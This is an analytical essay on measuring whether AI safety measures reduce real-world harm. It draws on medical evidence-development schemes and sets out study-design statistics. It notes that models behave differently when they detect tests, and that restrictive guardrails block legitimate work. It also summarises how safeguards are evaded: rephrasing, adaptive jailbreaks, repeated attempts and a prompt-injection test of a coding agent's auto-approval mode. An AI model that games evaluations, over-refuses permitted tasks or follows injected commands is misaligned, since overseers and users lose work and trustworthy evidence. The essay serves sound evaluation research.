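# Paying for evidence that AI safety measures reduce harm after deployment

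## What deployment evidence is and how medicine pays for it

A safety measure is anything a company adds to an AI system, or to the way it operates the system, to reduce harm, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, a ban on an abusive account, or a check on a user's age. Deployment evidence is evidence from real use about how much harm occurs with a safety measure compared with how much would occur without it. Such evidence is scarce. Companies mostly judge their measures by tests they run before release, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the research on AI risks, lists how much anyone can reduce those risks in real-world settings among the gaps in current knowledge.

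Medicine has long had a similar gap. New treatments often reach patients based on promising early results, and regulators have allowed them, or insurers have paid for them, on the condition that further studies follow. These arrangements are the closest existing model for AI safety measures, though parts of them have no counterpart in AI.

### Three safety measures

A misuse classifier is a program that reads what users send to a model, or what the model is about to send back, and blocks material that looks like help with a crime or a weapon. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes three leading developers that put stronger safeguards on new models because internal testing could not rule out that the models might help someone make biological weapons. The people a classifier is meant to stop can adapt to it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*,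 users sometimes get past technical safeguards by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

An age check sorts users so that children get a more restricted product. OpenAI began rolling one out for ChatGPT in January 2026 (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, a model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed, when its owner is usually active and what age the owner stated. Adults whom the model misclassifies as minors can confirm their age and return to the ordinary version.

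A crisis response changes what happens when a user seems to be in danger. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains how OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians to train its default model to recognise distress and guide people towards professional care. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a newer measure that lets an adult user nominate a friend or relative in advance, who then has a week to accept. If an automated monitor later flags a conversation about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained reviewers then look at the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they see a serious concern, the contact gets a short notice that includes none of the conversation. OpenAI gave no estimate of the effect on self-harm when it launched the feature.

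The company can immediately count a result of each measure: blocked requests, accounts in the under-18 version, and replies that clinicians approve of. Each count is a surrogate endpoint, an easily measured result that stands in for the harm of interest, and it may be a poor substitute. For example, a classifier could block thousands of curious students but miss the one person who has a laboratory and could cause harm.

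### Testing, monitoring and measuring an effect

Suppose a company adds a crisis-support measure to its chatbot and wants to know whether that was the right decision. It could test the measure before release, monitor for incidents afterwards, or quantify the harm the measure prevents. People often treat a result from one of these activities as if it came from another.

Staff can test a chatbot without real users by writing difficult conversations, running them through the chatbot and scoring the replies. OpenAI did this with more than 1,000 hard conversations about self-harm and suicide. Automated scoring found that 91% of the new model's replies met the company's standards, compared with 77% for the previous version. Clinicians also compared the new model with an older one, GPT-4o, and found that the new model gave 52% fewer undesired answers. The clinicians agreed with one another only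 71–77% of the time across the mental health topics they rated, so the standard is somewhat imprecise. OpenAI chose the automated test cases for their difficulty and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

Tests of this kind can establish a fair amount when the harm is common. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues against dismissing them and gives a formula for how large a test must be to support a given claim. At a harm rate of one percent, a clean run of 520 prompts, meaning one with no harmful replies, provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. If one prompt in a hundred produced a harmful reply, a run of 520 would be clean only about 0.5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 520), so a clean run would be strong evidence against a rate that high. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the run would be clean about 95%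 of the time, and the company would learn almost nothing from it about whether the rate was one in 10,000 or zero.

A bigger test solves that problem, but it still differs from real use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, point out that developers mostly run their tests in controlled environments, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models increasingly detect when some tests are under way and behave differently in them. Tests that use scripted messages also can't measure harm to users, because no real user is involved. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, cite a review which found that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative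 AI took account of how people and systems interact.

Rao and colleagues define monitoring broadly, as any measurement made after a system is at least partly in operation. They sort it by the question it addresses: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays consistent, how well it serves its users, whether it resists attack, whether it follows the rules, and how it affects human flourishing at large. Incident monitoring is the narrower job of watching for harm and recording it. It is valuable because it can catch harms nobody thought to test for. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of the US database for reports of vaccine side effects, which helped doctors discover that COVID-19 vaccination could inflame the heart muscle. Health authorities then issued a warning and adjusted the recommended dosing for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

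The invented company cannot learn from incident reports how many crises its measure prevented. Let R₁ be the rate of serious self-harm among users who have the measure, and R₀ the rate that the same users would have had without it. The measure's effect is R₀ − R₁, so any claim that it reduced harm includes a claim about R₀. The company can observe R₁ if it follows its users well enough, but nobody can observe R₀, because the same people cannot both have the measure and lack it over the same months. Someone has to estimate R₀ from a comparison group of similar people who went without the measure. The cleanest way to make one is a holdout group, which consists of users whom the company chooses at random to go without the safety measure, or to receive an alternative, so that it can estimate the effect. Testing and monitoring can also use comparisons, but both give useful results without them.

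Comparing this year with last year could mislead the company. Recorded crises might fall because a new product drew away the company's most vulnerable users, or rise because the measure is better at detecting crises. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and some disabled people, has met the same difficulty with medical treatments. CMS's guidance document *Coverage with Evidence Development* (2024) gives the example of the pandemic, when people changed their use of health care so much that studies from the period became hard to interpret. CMS considers it often impossible to isolate a treatment's effect convincingly without a suitable comparison group, usually one that researchers follow over the same period.

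Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The online safety regulator, eSafety, is following more than 4,000 children and their parents for two years to see what changes. It reported that after three months the share of under-16s with an account had fallen from 52.4% to 42.1%, but it considers it too early to judge the outcomes the law was meant to improve. More time alone will not show whether the law caused any change in those outcomes, because it took effect everywhere at once and left no comparison group. The methodology report for eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026) proposes comparing children who keep to the restrictions with children who do not, and acknowledges that this cannot fully rule out other explanations. Families that comply may well have differed from the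 rest before the law took effect.

In its account of its crisis response, OpenAI estimated that the rate of replies on self-harm and suicide that fell short of its standards dropped by 65% as it rolled out the new model and other safeguards. This is better evidence than a laboratory score because it comes from real traffic. But it only measures what the model writes, and OpenAI did not report whether fewer users hurt themselves.

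### Who decides what in medicine

In medicine, different bodies handle different parts of the decision about a new treatment. The regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether a company may sell it. Health technology assessment is a review of a treatment's effects and costs, used to help decide whether a health system should pay for it. Assessors compare the treatment with what doctors already use, and often consider its ethical and organisational consequences. The payer is the public body or insurer that decides whether to pay.

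The evidence that gets a drug approved may not be enough for a payer to decide whether to cover it. Medicare generally covers only what is "reasonable and necessary" for its own patients, who tend to be older and to have several illnesses, and CMS notes that the trials behind an FDA application have historically enrolled too few such patients. Those trials also tend to report laboratory values or scans, while payers want to know about survival and quality of life. An assessor facing such a gap can ask whether to decide now or learn more first. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after learning more rather than deciding now.

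### One drug from early result to final decision

A hypothetical drug is meant to treat a disease that slowly destroys the kidneys. In a six-month trial, it lowers the protein in patients' urine. Doctors have some reason to think less protein means slower damage, but patients want to stay off dialysis, and six months is too short to find out whether they will.

Under conditional approval, a regulator lets a company sell a drug on incomplete evidence and obliges it to complete the evidence later. The American version is called accelerated approval. According to CMS's summary of the rule, the FDA accepts a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, whereas a surrogate endpoint used for full approval must be validated. The company must then run a confirmatory study to test whether the expected benefit is real. A study that a drug regulator legally requires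 after approval is called a post-marketing requirement.

The assessors report that nobody knows whether the drug delays dialysis or how it affects patients over 75. The payer could refuse to cover it and deny patients a drug that may work, or cover it for everyone and lose its best chance of answering those questions. A middle option is coverage with evidence development, in which the payer pays for a treatment on condition that someone collects data about its effects. Under Medicare's version, patients receive the drug within an approved study or with additional data collection. The company commits to a written schedule of milestones, submits its protocol and analysis plan before the study starts, and agrees with the agency in advance on what result would count as success. It must justify leaving out a concurrent comparison group. Final results are due within 12 months of the study's primary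 completion date.

*Analysis of Requirements for Coverage with Evidence Development (CED)*, a draft prepared for AHRQ, the agency that reviews these studies with CMS, describes the conditions Medicare set for covering a class of Alzheimer's drugs. The drugs target amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain. Investigators had to find out whether the drugs meaningfully improved patients' health in ordinary practice, whether benefits and harms such as brain bleeding depended on the patient, the clinician or the setting, and how those benefits and harms changed over time. If the evidence for a drug rested on a surrogate endpoint, Medicare would pay for it only inside a randomised trial. Medicare would accept a non-randomised comparison using registry data if the study measured outcomes that matter directly to patients.

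The confirmatory study of the kidney drug follows patients on the drug and patients on standard care for several years and counts how many in each group need dialysis. If the drug delays dialysis, the regulator can grant full approval and the payer can drop its condition. If it does not, the regulator can withdraw the approval and the payer can stop paying. The study may also be inconclusive or late, as such studies often are. AHRQ lists three possible outcomes for conditional coverage under Medicare: national coverage, national refusal, or leaving the decision to the regional contractors that administer the programme. CMS holds that conditional coverage should not last indefinitely, but by August 2024 only three of its 27 such decisions had ended in unconditional national coverage.

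### The same roles in AI

A drug keeps its chemical composition, but an AI company may change its model next month, and the people using or attacking the model change too. As the model and these people change, a study becomes less relevant. This loss of relevance, called evidence decay, will be much faster for a classifier than for a kidney drug. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) rightly concludes that this instability makes studies harder to design and interpret, but that researchers can still measure cause and effect, just as they can establish that a drug works without knowing how.

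The division of labour carries over less well.

| Role in medicine | Question it answers | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | What can we make and sell? | The AI company, which usually also chooses its own safety measures |
| Regulator | May the company sell this? | Public authorities, under new laws that deal largely with transparency and risk management |
| Assessor | Does it work well enough to justify its cost? | No body with this as its standing task |
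| Payer | Should we pay for it? | No separate buyer of safety measures |

AI safety measures seem to lack an outside payer, judging by how companies supply them. A health system buys a kidney drug as a separate item with its own price, whereas an AI company builds a chatbot's crisis response, bears the cost and ships it inside the product. Rao and colleagues observe a growing market in tools for monitoring AI systems, but a company that buys such a tool for its own product is still judging its own purchase. Medicare can withhold money from a manufacturer until it agrees to a study, but an AI company loses no such payment if its crisis response does nothing. The company also has a reason to wait for a competitor to run the study, because it could then read the results without sharing the cost, which economists call free riding.

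AI also lacks a body responsible for finding out whether safety measures work. Developers have the data, government institutes study methods, and academics publish evaluations when they can get access. Yet policymakers have limited information about how effective different safety practices are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Rao and colleagues list who should monitor deployed systems as an open question. Weidinger and colleagues argue that evaluation needs funded institutions. Even running one shared set of tests on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones, and it produced no evidence from real use.

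The Australian evaluation gives some idea of what ownership would involve. eSafety funds and leads the work through a research team separate from the staff who implement the law. Eleven outside experts advise on design and interpretation. The academic partners have a written right to publish whatever they find, and eSafety may check their manuscripts for factual accuracy and confidential material but cannot block publication. The work has a deadline because the findings will feed into a review that the law requires. A regulator is an imperfect judge of a policy it enforces, and eSafety acknowledges that its role may affect how families answer its surveys.

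## Choosing the harm to measure

The invented company runs a chatbot with 50 million users. Each year the chatbot flags 1 million of them as possibly in crisis, and 1% of those, or 10,000 people, receive hospital treatment for self-harm within 90 days. The company hopes its new crisis-support measure will cut that number by a tenth.

### A claim that a study could refute

Almost any result is compatible with the claim that "the measure makes the chatbot safer". To make the claim testable, the company has to specify which harm it means, in whom, over what period and compared with what. It could claim, for example, that among users whom the chatbot flags as possibly in crisis, the new measure lowers the share who receive hospital treatment for self-harm within 90 days from 1% to 0.9%, compared with the chatbot's existing response. That claim would be false if a study found a share of 1% both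 with and without the measure, and was large enough to rule out a difference of 0.1 percentage points.

The harm should be something plainly bad. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) points out that useful advice often changes what people believe or do, so a change in users is no proof of harm. An assessment has to specify an adverse outcome and then examine how it relates to use of the AI. Hospital treatment for self-harm qualifies, and hospitals record it whether or not the person keeps using the chatbot. But a good crisis response might persuade someone already injured to go to hospital, which would raise the count even though the response helped. The company could partly guard against this by recording how serious the injuries were. It could also count deaths, though these are much rarer and therefore harder to compare.

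The company also has to choose the study's users before the measure can affect them. Suppose a detector flags 1 million users, 1% of whom need hospital treatment. If the measure came with a more sensitive detector that flagged another million, 0.2% of whom needed treatment, the share among all flagged users would fall to 0.6% even if the measure prevented no injuries. So the company has to use the same detector to select users for both sides of the comparison.

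Ninety days is a reasonable period for studying a crisis, but it would miss harms that build up slowly. Li and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply might be kind and within the rules, yet over many sessions the user could find it harder to consider other explanations. They offer this as a scenario and don't claim it is common. To measure this kind of harm, the company would need a longer study and a different outcome measure.

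How much a safety measure appears to help can depend on what it is compared with. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tested AI assistants for biology in which developers had added controllers to a commercial provider's model. Two of these systems looked good at telling hazardous requests from closely matched harmless ones. But when the contributions were separated, the provider's model accounted for a gain of 55.3 points, and the added controllers for −4.3 and 0.0. Anyone who compared the complete systems with an unprotected model would have credited the controllers with protection that the provider's model already gave. The title of another paper, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), describes the same problem for monitors. To decide whether to add a measure, a company should compare its system with and without that measure, keeping every other existing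 protection in place.

It also helps to state the hoped-for effect as a number of people. Reducing 10,000 by a tenth means 1,000 fewer people in hospital each year, or one fewer for every 1,000 flagged users. Doctors call the number of people treated for each bad outcome prevented the number needed to treat. The number needed to harm is how many people must receive something before one extra person comes to harm. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) proposes publishing the number needed to harm beside every safety benchmark score, for the configuration in which a company deploys the model. This would make scores easier to interpret, but if the number comes from benchmark results, each "harm" is a failed test item that may not have hurt anyone.

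### What refusal rates and attack success rates count

The usual measures of AI safety are the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts to get harmful output that work. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on how reliably they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when the requests use common adversarial techniques. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

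Both rates are surrogate endpoints, like the urine protein in the kidney example. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a proxy supports a claim about the real endpoint only if it predicts that endpoint in the population that matters. A company that cites a refusal rate as evidence of less harm should therefore give some evidence that the rate predicts harm.

*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) gives a formal test for whether a benchmark score is enough to make a decision. Let E(s) be the evidence that a benchmark records about a system s, and D(s) the right decision about that system, such as whether to deploy it. The benchmark settles the decision only if D can be written as a function of E, meaning that any two systems with the same evidence call for the same decision. A single pair of systems with the same evidence but different right decisions shows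 that the benchmark is insufficient. For example, two crisis measures might both produce approved replies 91% of the time, while users act on the advice from one and ignore the advice from the other. Further analysis of the 91% couldn't distinguish them, because the benchmark didn't record what users did.

The scores can also be wrong about the outputs themselves, because they depend on judging which replies are harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared several automated judges. The simplest counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of 37 stock refusal phrases, so it would count nonsense as a success. Another, which detects toxic language, flagged three of 1,040 replies to one type of attack but none of the 48 that the researchers had labelled successful. Most of those 48 gave harmful instructions in civil language.

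Models used as judges sometimes refuse to grade a reply. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the judge refused to grade 240 of 8,003 replies. Counting these as safe would have understated attack success by seven to nine percentage points for each defence. The paper also warns against relying on block rates, since a prompt that gets past a filter still has to elicit something harmful. Attacks succeeded 74% of the time against the undefended model. A guard model, a second model that screens the traffic, cut this to 3%, but five of the six other safeguards left it roughly unchanged.

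An attack success rate may also overstate the danger. *Confusion is the Final Barrier* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility that in many attacks counted as successful, one model fabricates something that sounds criminal and a second model accepts it as real. Such a reply would count against the developer even though it wouldn't help a criminal.

### How the scores part from harm

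Attackers adapt to defences, which can make the defences less effective. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tested a combined defence on 100 harmful behaviours. Against a fixed set of attacks, the defence cut the number that succeeded by two thirds, from 33 to 11. Against an attacker who revised each attempt after seeing the model's reply, it cut the number by only a third, from 72 to 48. Even an attacker who never saw the replies got 41 behaviours past the defence. The defence helped in every version of the test, but a company that published only the first result would have overstated the benefit.

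Attackers can undo much of a safety measure's effect just by trying repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. Suppose a classifier halves the attack success rate, q, from 10% to 5%. This halves the chance of success for someone who tries once, but only lowers it from 99% to 92% for someone who tries 50 times. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can limit k by banning accounts after a few tries, which is a reason to evaluate the classifier and the bans together.

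Attackers can also switch to another service. Suppose a classifier stops 100 people who would otherwise have committed fraud with the chatbot's help. If 60 of them switch and half of those succeed, the classifier has prevented 70 frauds, although the company would count 100 from its own logs. A company might reasonably want to know only how much harm its own product causes, while a government deciding whether to require the classifier everywhere needs to know the total across services. Anyone claiming a reduction in harm should specify which they mean. The total is much harder to measure because the company cannot see what happens on other services.

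A safety measure may drive distressed users away. Suppose the crisis-support measure feels intrusive and a fifth of flagged users stop using the chatbot. If they used to send as many crisis messages as the other flagged users, the number of crisis messages will fall by a fifth, which will look like success. Some of the people who left may be talking to a friend or a doctor, and others may have nobody. The company still has to count all of them when it measures harm, and it can't do that with chat logs.

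A safety measure can also block harmless users, and one that stops an AI agent from doing anything will prevent nearly every attack. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a guardrail for agents that use tools such as email and booking systems. Across six kinds of work, the guardrail reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 59.9% to 2.5%, but it also reduced the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks from 60.2% to 24.3%, and to zero in travel, finance and law. Many of the failed tasks required the agent to change something, such as making a booking or sending an email, which the read-only setup could not authorize.

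The layered defence also wrongly refused more safe prompts. On one model, its attack success rate fell by only 2.9 percentage points for each extra percentage point of safe prompts refused, compared with 11.7 points for a simple reminder to the model. The 250 safe prompts in that test were designed to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. The biology study set a 20% limit on the burden for harmless requests, but the upper confidence bounds for its two systems were 51.8% and 40.9%.

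Blocking harmless users can cause harm. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) argues that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams responding to attacks, while their adversaries face no such restrictions. Bianco works in the security industry and writes from the defenders' side, but the mechanism is plausible. A classifier that stops one intruder but delays ten defenders could either increase or reduce the number of successful intrusions.

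The number of blocked requests is an especially poor guide, because harmful requests are usually a small share of the traffic. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a classifier catches 90 of them while wrongly blocking 0.5% of the rest. It will block about 5,000 harmless requests, which is 98% of everything it blocks. Making the classifier worse at recognising harmless requests would increase the count.

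### Company figures from live use

OpenAI's estimated 65% drop in substandard replies about self-harm and suicide is one of the better figures companies have published from live use. Like the company's test scores, it measures the model's replies rather than what happened to users.

The same is true of some plans for future evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' policies for managing severe risks, gave one developer a score of 25% for proof that its safeguards would be sufficient. The developer lists several ways it might check them, including how often monitoring and user reports have revealed successful attacks in past deployments. That check would provide evidence from real use, but the evidence would still be about outputs. According to the review, the developer does not explicitly commit to any of these checks and leaves the judgement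 to an internal advisory group.

The invented company could count several things between a reply and an injury. Those further down the table are closer to the harm, but they are also slower and more expensive to collect.

| What the company counts | How it could improve while self-harm stays the same |
|---|---|
| Replies that meet clinicians' standards | Users ignore the better replies |
| Crisis messages | Distressed users leave, or avoid the words that trigger the measure |
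| Users who open a link to a helpline | The people who open it would have sought help anyway |
| Users who say a month later that they feel better | Those who are doing worst do not answer |
| Hospital treatment for self-harm within 90 days | Injured users stay away from hospital |

OpenAI's figures all belong in the first row. The Australian count of under-16s with social media accounts belongs in a later row because it concerns what children do. Most of the real-world evidence that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds missing belongs in the last row.

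The upper rows are still useful. If the new replies were no better than the old ones, the company could avoid paying for a hospital study. If the study found no effect, the intermediate counts would help explain why, for example by showing that almost nobody opened the link.

### Harms common enough to count

Random variation sets a rough limit on which harms anyone can study by counting. When events happen independently, a yearly count of N typically varies by about the square root of N. The 10,000 hospital cases would vary by about 100, so a 10% fall, or 1,000 cases, would stand out if nothing else changed. For a harm that happened 100 times a year, a 10% fall would be ten cases, about the same as the usual variation. For one that happened ten times a year, it would be a single case, less than the usual variation of about three. A real study needs a wider margin than this because it compares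 two groups and has to follow enough people in each.

Companies often report that they saw no harm at all. The rule of three says how much this is worth. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so zero events in n cases means, with 95% confidence, a rate of no more than about 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that after 520 prompts with no events, the rate could still be as high as about 0.57%, or one in 174. After 2,100, it could be as high as one in 701.

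A small pilot of the crisis-support measure could put an upper limit on the rate of hospital treatment without showing whether the measure lowers it. Suppose the company gives the measure to 300 flagged users and none of them needs hospital treatment. The rule of three puts the rate at no more than 1%, which is the rate the company would expect without the measure. The chance of seeing no cases would be 4.9% if the measure did nothing and 6.6% if it worked as hoped and lowered the rate to 0.9%. The result would be unlikely either way and would hardly help to tell the two possibilities apart.

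The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and that they resemble the cases that matter. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a test in which both assumptions cause problems. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Auto Mode, a setting in its coding agent Claude Code that replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. The testers tried to smuggle in commands through material the agent read. They ran 72 scenarios ten times each and never succeeded. If all 720 runs were independent, the rule would put the success rate below about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are likely to turn out alike. If they always did, the test would contain only 72 independent trials, and the limit would be about 4%.

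The standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. Even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce the 720 trials to the equivalent of about 379 independent ones. The firm's result of zero covered only its 72 scenarios, and no such correction can extend it to other attacks. The security researcher Johann Rehberger later designed a targeted attack outside those scenarios that succeeded roughly 60–80% of the time in a small sample.

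Safety benchmarks differ measurably from real use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, and the prompts might be much closer to what real attackers send. The paper identifies no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

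Readers often can't apply the rule of three because they don't know the number of trials. The paper reviewed nine public safety documents from leading developers and found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful cases and trials.

### Standing in for a rare catastrophe

Counting incidents is not a workable way to measure the harms that worry many safety researchers most. Suppose that, without a classifier, the chance of someone using a model to carry out a mass-casualty attack is 1% a year, and that the classifier halves it. The chance of a decade without an attack is about 90% without the classifier and 95% with it. Ten years without an attack would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the classifier worked, and by then it would have been through many versions.

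Larger benchmarks do not solve this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates how much a clean run lowers the odds that a model has a worrying rate of harm rather than half that rate. If the worrying rate is below about one in 72,000, even 100,000 clean, independent prompts cannot halve those odds. The evidence required also depends on the stakes. A regulator that starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay would need 915 clean prompts if the worrying rate were one in 100, and 92,097 if it were one in 10,000. Where the rate may be too low for any feasible test, the paper recommends that developers say so and name the other evidence they are relying on.

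One alternative is to break the path to the catastrophe into steps and measure the steps that happen more often. Somebody has to try, get past the safeguards, receive information that really helps, and then carry out the attack:

risk = attempts × P(gets past safeguards) × P(the information is enough) × P(the attack succeeds)

Each probability is conditional on the steps before it. Bans and flagged conversations give a company some idea of the first term, though only for the people it catches. It can estimate the second by hiring skilled people to attack the system, and the third through uplift trials, in which people attempt a related but safe task with or without the model's help. The last term is mostly guesswork. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* covers measures that act at different steps, from filtering dangerous material out of the training data to controlling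 who has access to the model. A measure that halves one term without changing the others halves the risk, even if nobody knows how large the risk was. But the other terms may rise. For example, a classifier that deters amateurs may leave the attackers who are most capable of completing the later steps.

Skilled attacks can provide far more information than a fixed list of prompts if they distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones. Suppose a red team's campaigns break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine, because 90% of safe systems survive a campaign and only 10% of unsafe ones do. If unsafe systems produced harm once in 1,000 prompts and safe ones half as often, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without harm to provide as much evidence. If the team also broke 90% of safe systems, its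 failure would provide no information, even though its success rate against unsafe systems would be the same. The paper therefore treats attack success as the wrong measure of a red team's worth.

To measure its 90% success rate against unsafe systems, the team needs a positive control, a system known to be unsafe, such as a copy of the model without its safeguards. According to the paper, developers routinely build such copies, but almost none publish how often their testers succeed against them. The corresponding rate for safe systems is harder to estimate, because it requires a system that everyone agrees is safe. A whole campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 messages, each in response to the last reply.

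A company could also study the same classifier on a more common harm, such as fraud, and count victims. This would provide evidence about outcomes and could expose general weaknesses, such as banned users opening new accounts. The findings would apply to weapons only to the extent that the two kinds of attacker behave alike, and someone planning a mass-casualty attack may be more patient than a fraudster with thousands of other targets. The company should therefore claim only what it measured, in terms specific enough for another team to refute, such as "Skilled testers with two weeks and no inside help failed to obtain a usable protocol in nine of ten campaigns."

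## Designing the study inside a live AI service

The harm that the crisis-support measure addresses is common enough for the company to study in ordinary use. The company still has to estimate R₀, the rate of hospital treatment that flagged users would have had without the measure. A randomised holdout group gives the most reliable estimate. If a company can't assign individual users at random, it can randomise the order of a rollout, compare users on either side of a classifier's threshold, or compare its service with another over time. Each of these methods needs stronger assumptions than the one before it.

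### A randomised holdout group

The company assigns each flagged user at random to the new measure or to the chatbot's existing response, then compares hospital treatment in the two groups. With enough users, random assignment makes the groups similar in other respects, even unrecorded ones such as whether a user lives alone. The difference in hospital treatment therefore estimates the measure's effect.

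Koko, a much smaller app whose users help one another with their worries, has done something close to this. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) describes the study. The app randomised 39,450 people as they signed up and later identified posts by 1,580 of them as possible crises. All 1,580 saw a list of crisis services. The app also asked about half of them how likely they were to use the services, and offered the reluctant ones short answers to common fears, such as that calling a helpline brings the police. Among people who answered a follow-up survey, use of crisis services was 23% higher in the group with the extra step.

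The random assignment was sound, but the follow-up was weak. Only 41.3% of the flagged users answered, typically about 11 hours after seeing the list, and those who didn't answer were slightly more likely to be at high risk. The survey came from the app that had just urged half of them to seek help, so some may have given the answers they thought were expected. Koko kept no names, which protected its users' privacy but ruled out checking hospital records.

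A holdout comparison has to count everyone in the group they were assigned to, even those who ignore the measure, because people who choose to use it differ from people who don't. Uptake can be low. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) reports a trial of two outreach programmes among 18,882 American outpatients with frequent suicidal thoughts. Only 31% of those offered one programme and 39% of those offered the other actively took part.

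The design also assumes that one user's assignment doesn't affect another's outcome, and that the people the company loses touch with are similar in both groups. It fails if many people in the holdout group get the measure anyway, for example through a second account. It suits crisis responses best, because they act on one person at a time and the holdout group can receive the existing response.

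### How many people the crisis study needs

Let p₀ be the share of users who need hospital treatment with the existing response and p₁ the share with the new measure. The number needed in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

The value of z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm. At the usual 5% level it is 1.960, which means that a useless measure would appear to have some effect, good or bad, one time in 20. The value of z₂ sets the power, the chance of detecting a real effect of the stated size. For 80% power it is 0.842. For a fall from 1.0% to 0.9%:

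(1.960 + 0.842)² ≈ 7.85

0.01 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0.991 = 0.018819

(0.01 − 0.009)² = 0.000001

n ≈ 7.85 × 0.018819 ÷ 0.000001 ≈ 148,000

With 148,000 people in each group, the company would expect 1,480 hospital cases with the existing response and 1,332 with the new one. That difference of 148 is 2.8 times the roughly 53 cases by which chance alone would typically move it. Because the formula squares the effect, halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.95%, rather than to 0.9%, would take about 606,000 people per group.

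The two groups together need 296,000 people. The chatbot flags 1 million users a year. If one in five agrees to let researchers link their hospital records, the study gains 200,000 people a year and enrolment takes about 18 months. Researchers then have to follow the last person for 90 days and wait for the hospitals' data. If they didn't need permission to see the records, they could follow every flagged user and enrolment would take less than four months.

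Some of these inputs could easily be worse than assumed. Users who agree to linkage may be in less danger than those who refuse. If their rate of harm were 0.5%, detecting the same one-tenth reduction would take about 297,000 people per group. If instead a fifth of the holdout group got the measure by some other route, the gap between the groups would shrink and the study would need about 228,000 people per group. A short pilot could check both the rate of harm and the share of the holdout group getting the measure before the company commits to the full study.

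*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) is the nearest thing to a standard for such studies. It sets out 33 guidelines for trials that compare people given access to AI with people who lack it. The guidelines concern AI's effect on human performance rather than safety measures, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. Most still apply here, such as choosing a single primary outcome in advance and tracking who actually received what. For new claims about AI's effects, they recommend a significance level of 0.5% instead of 5%, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. At that level, the crisis study would need about 250,500 people per group and 30 months of enrolment. The stricter level makes sense for a surprising result picked out of many, but for one outcome fixed in advance it doesn't seem worth the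 extra year, since the product will keep changing in the meantime.

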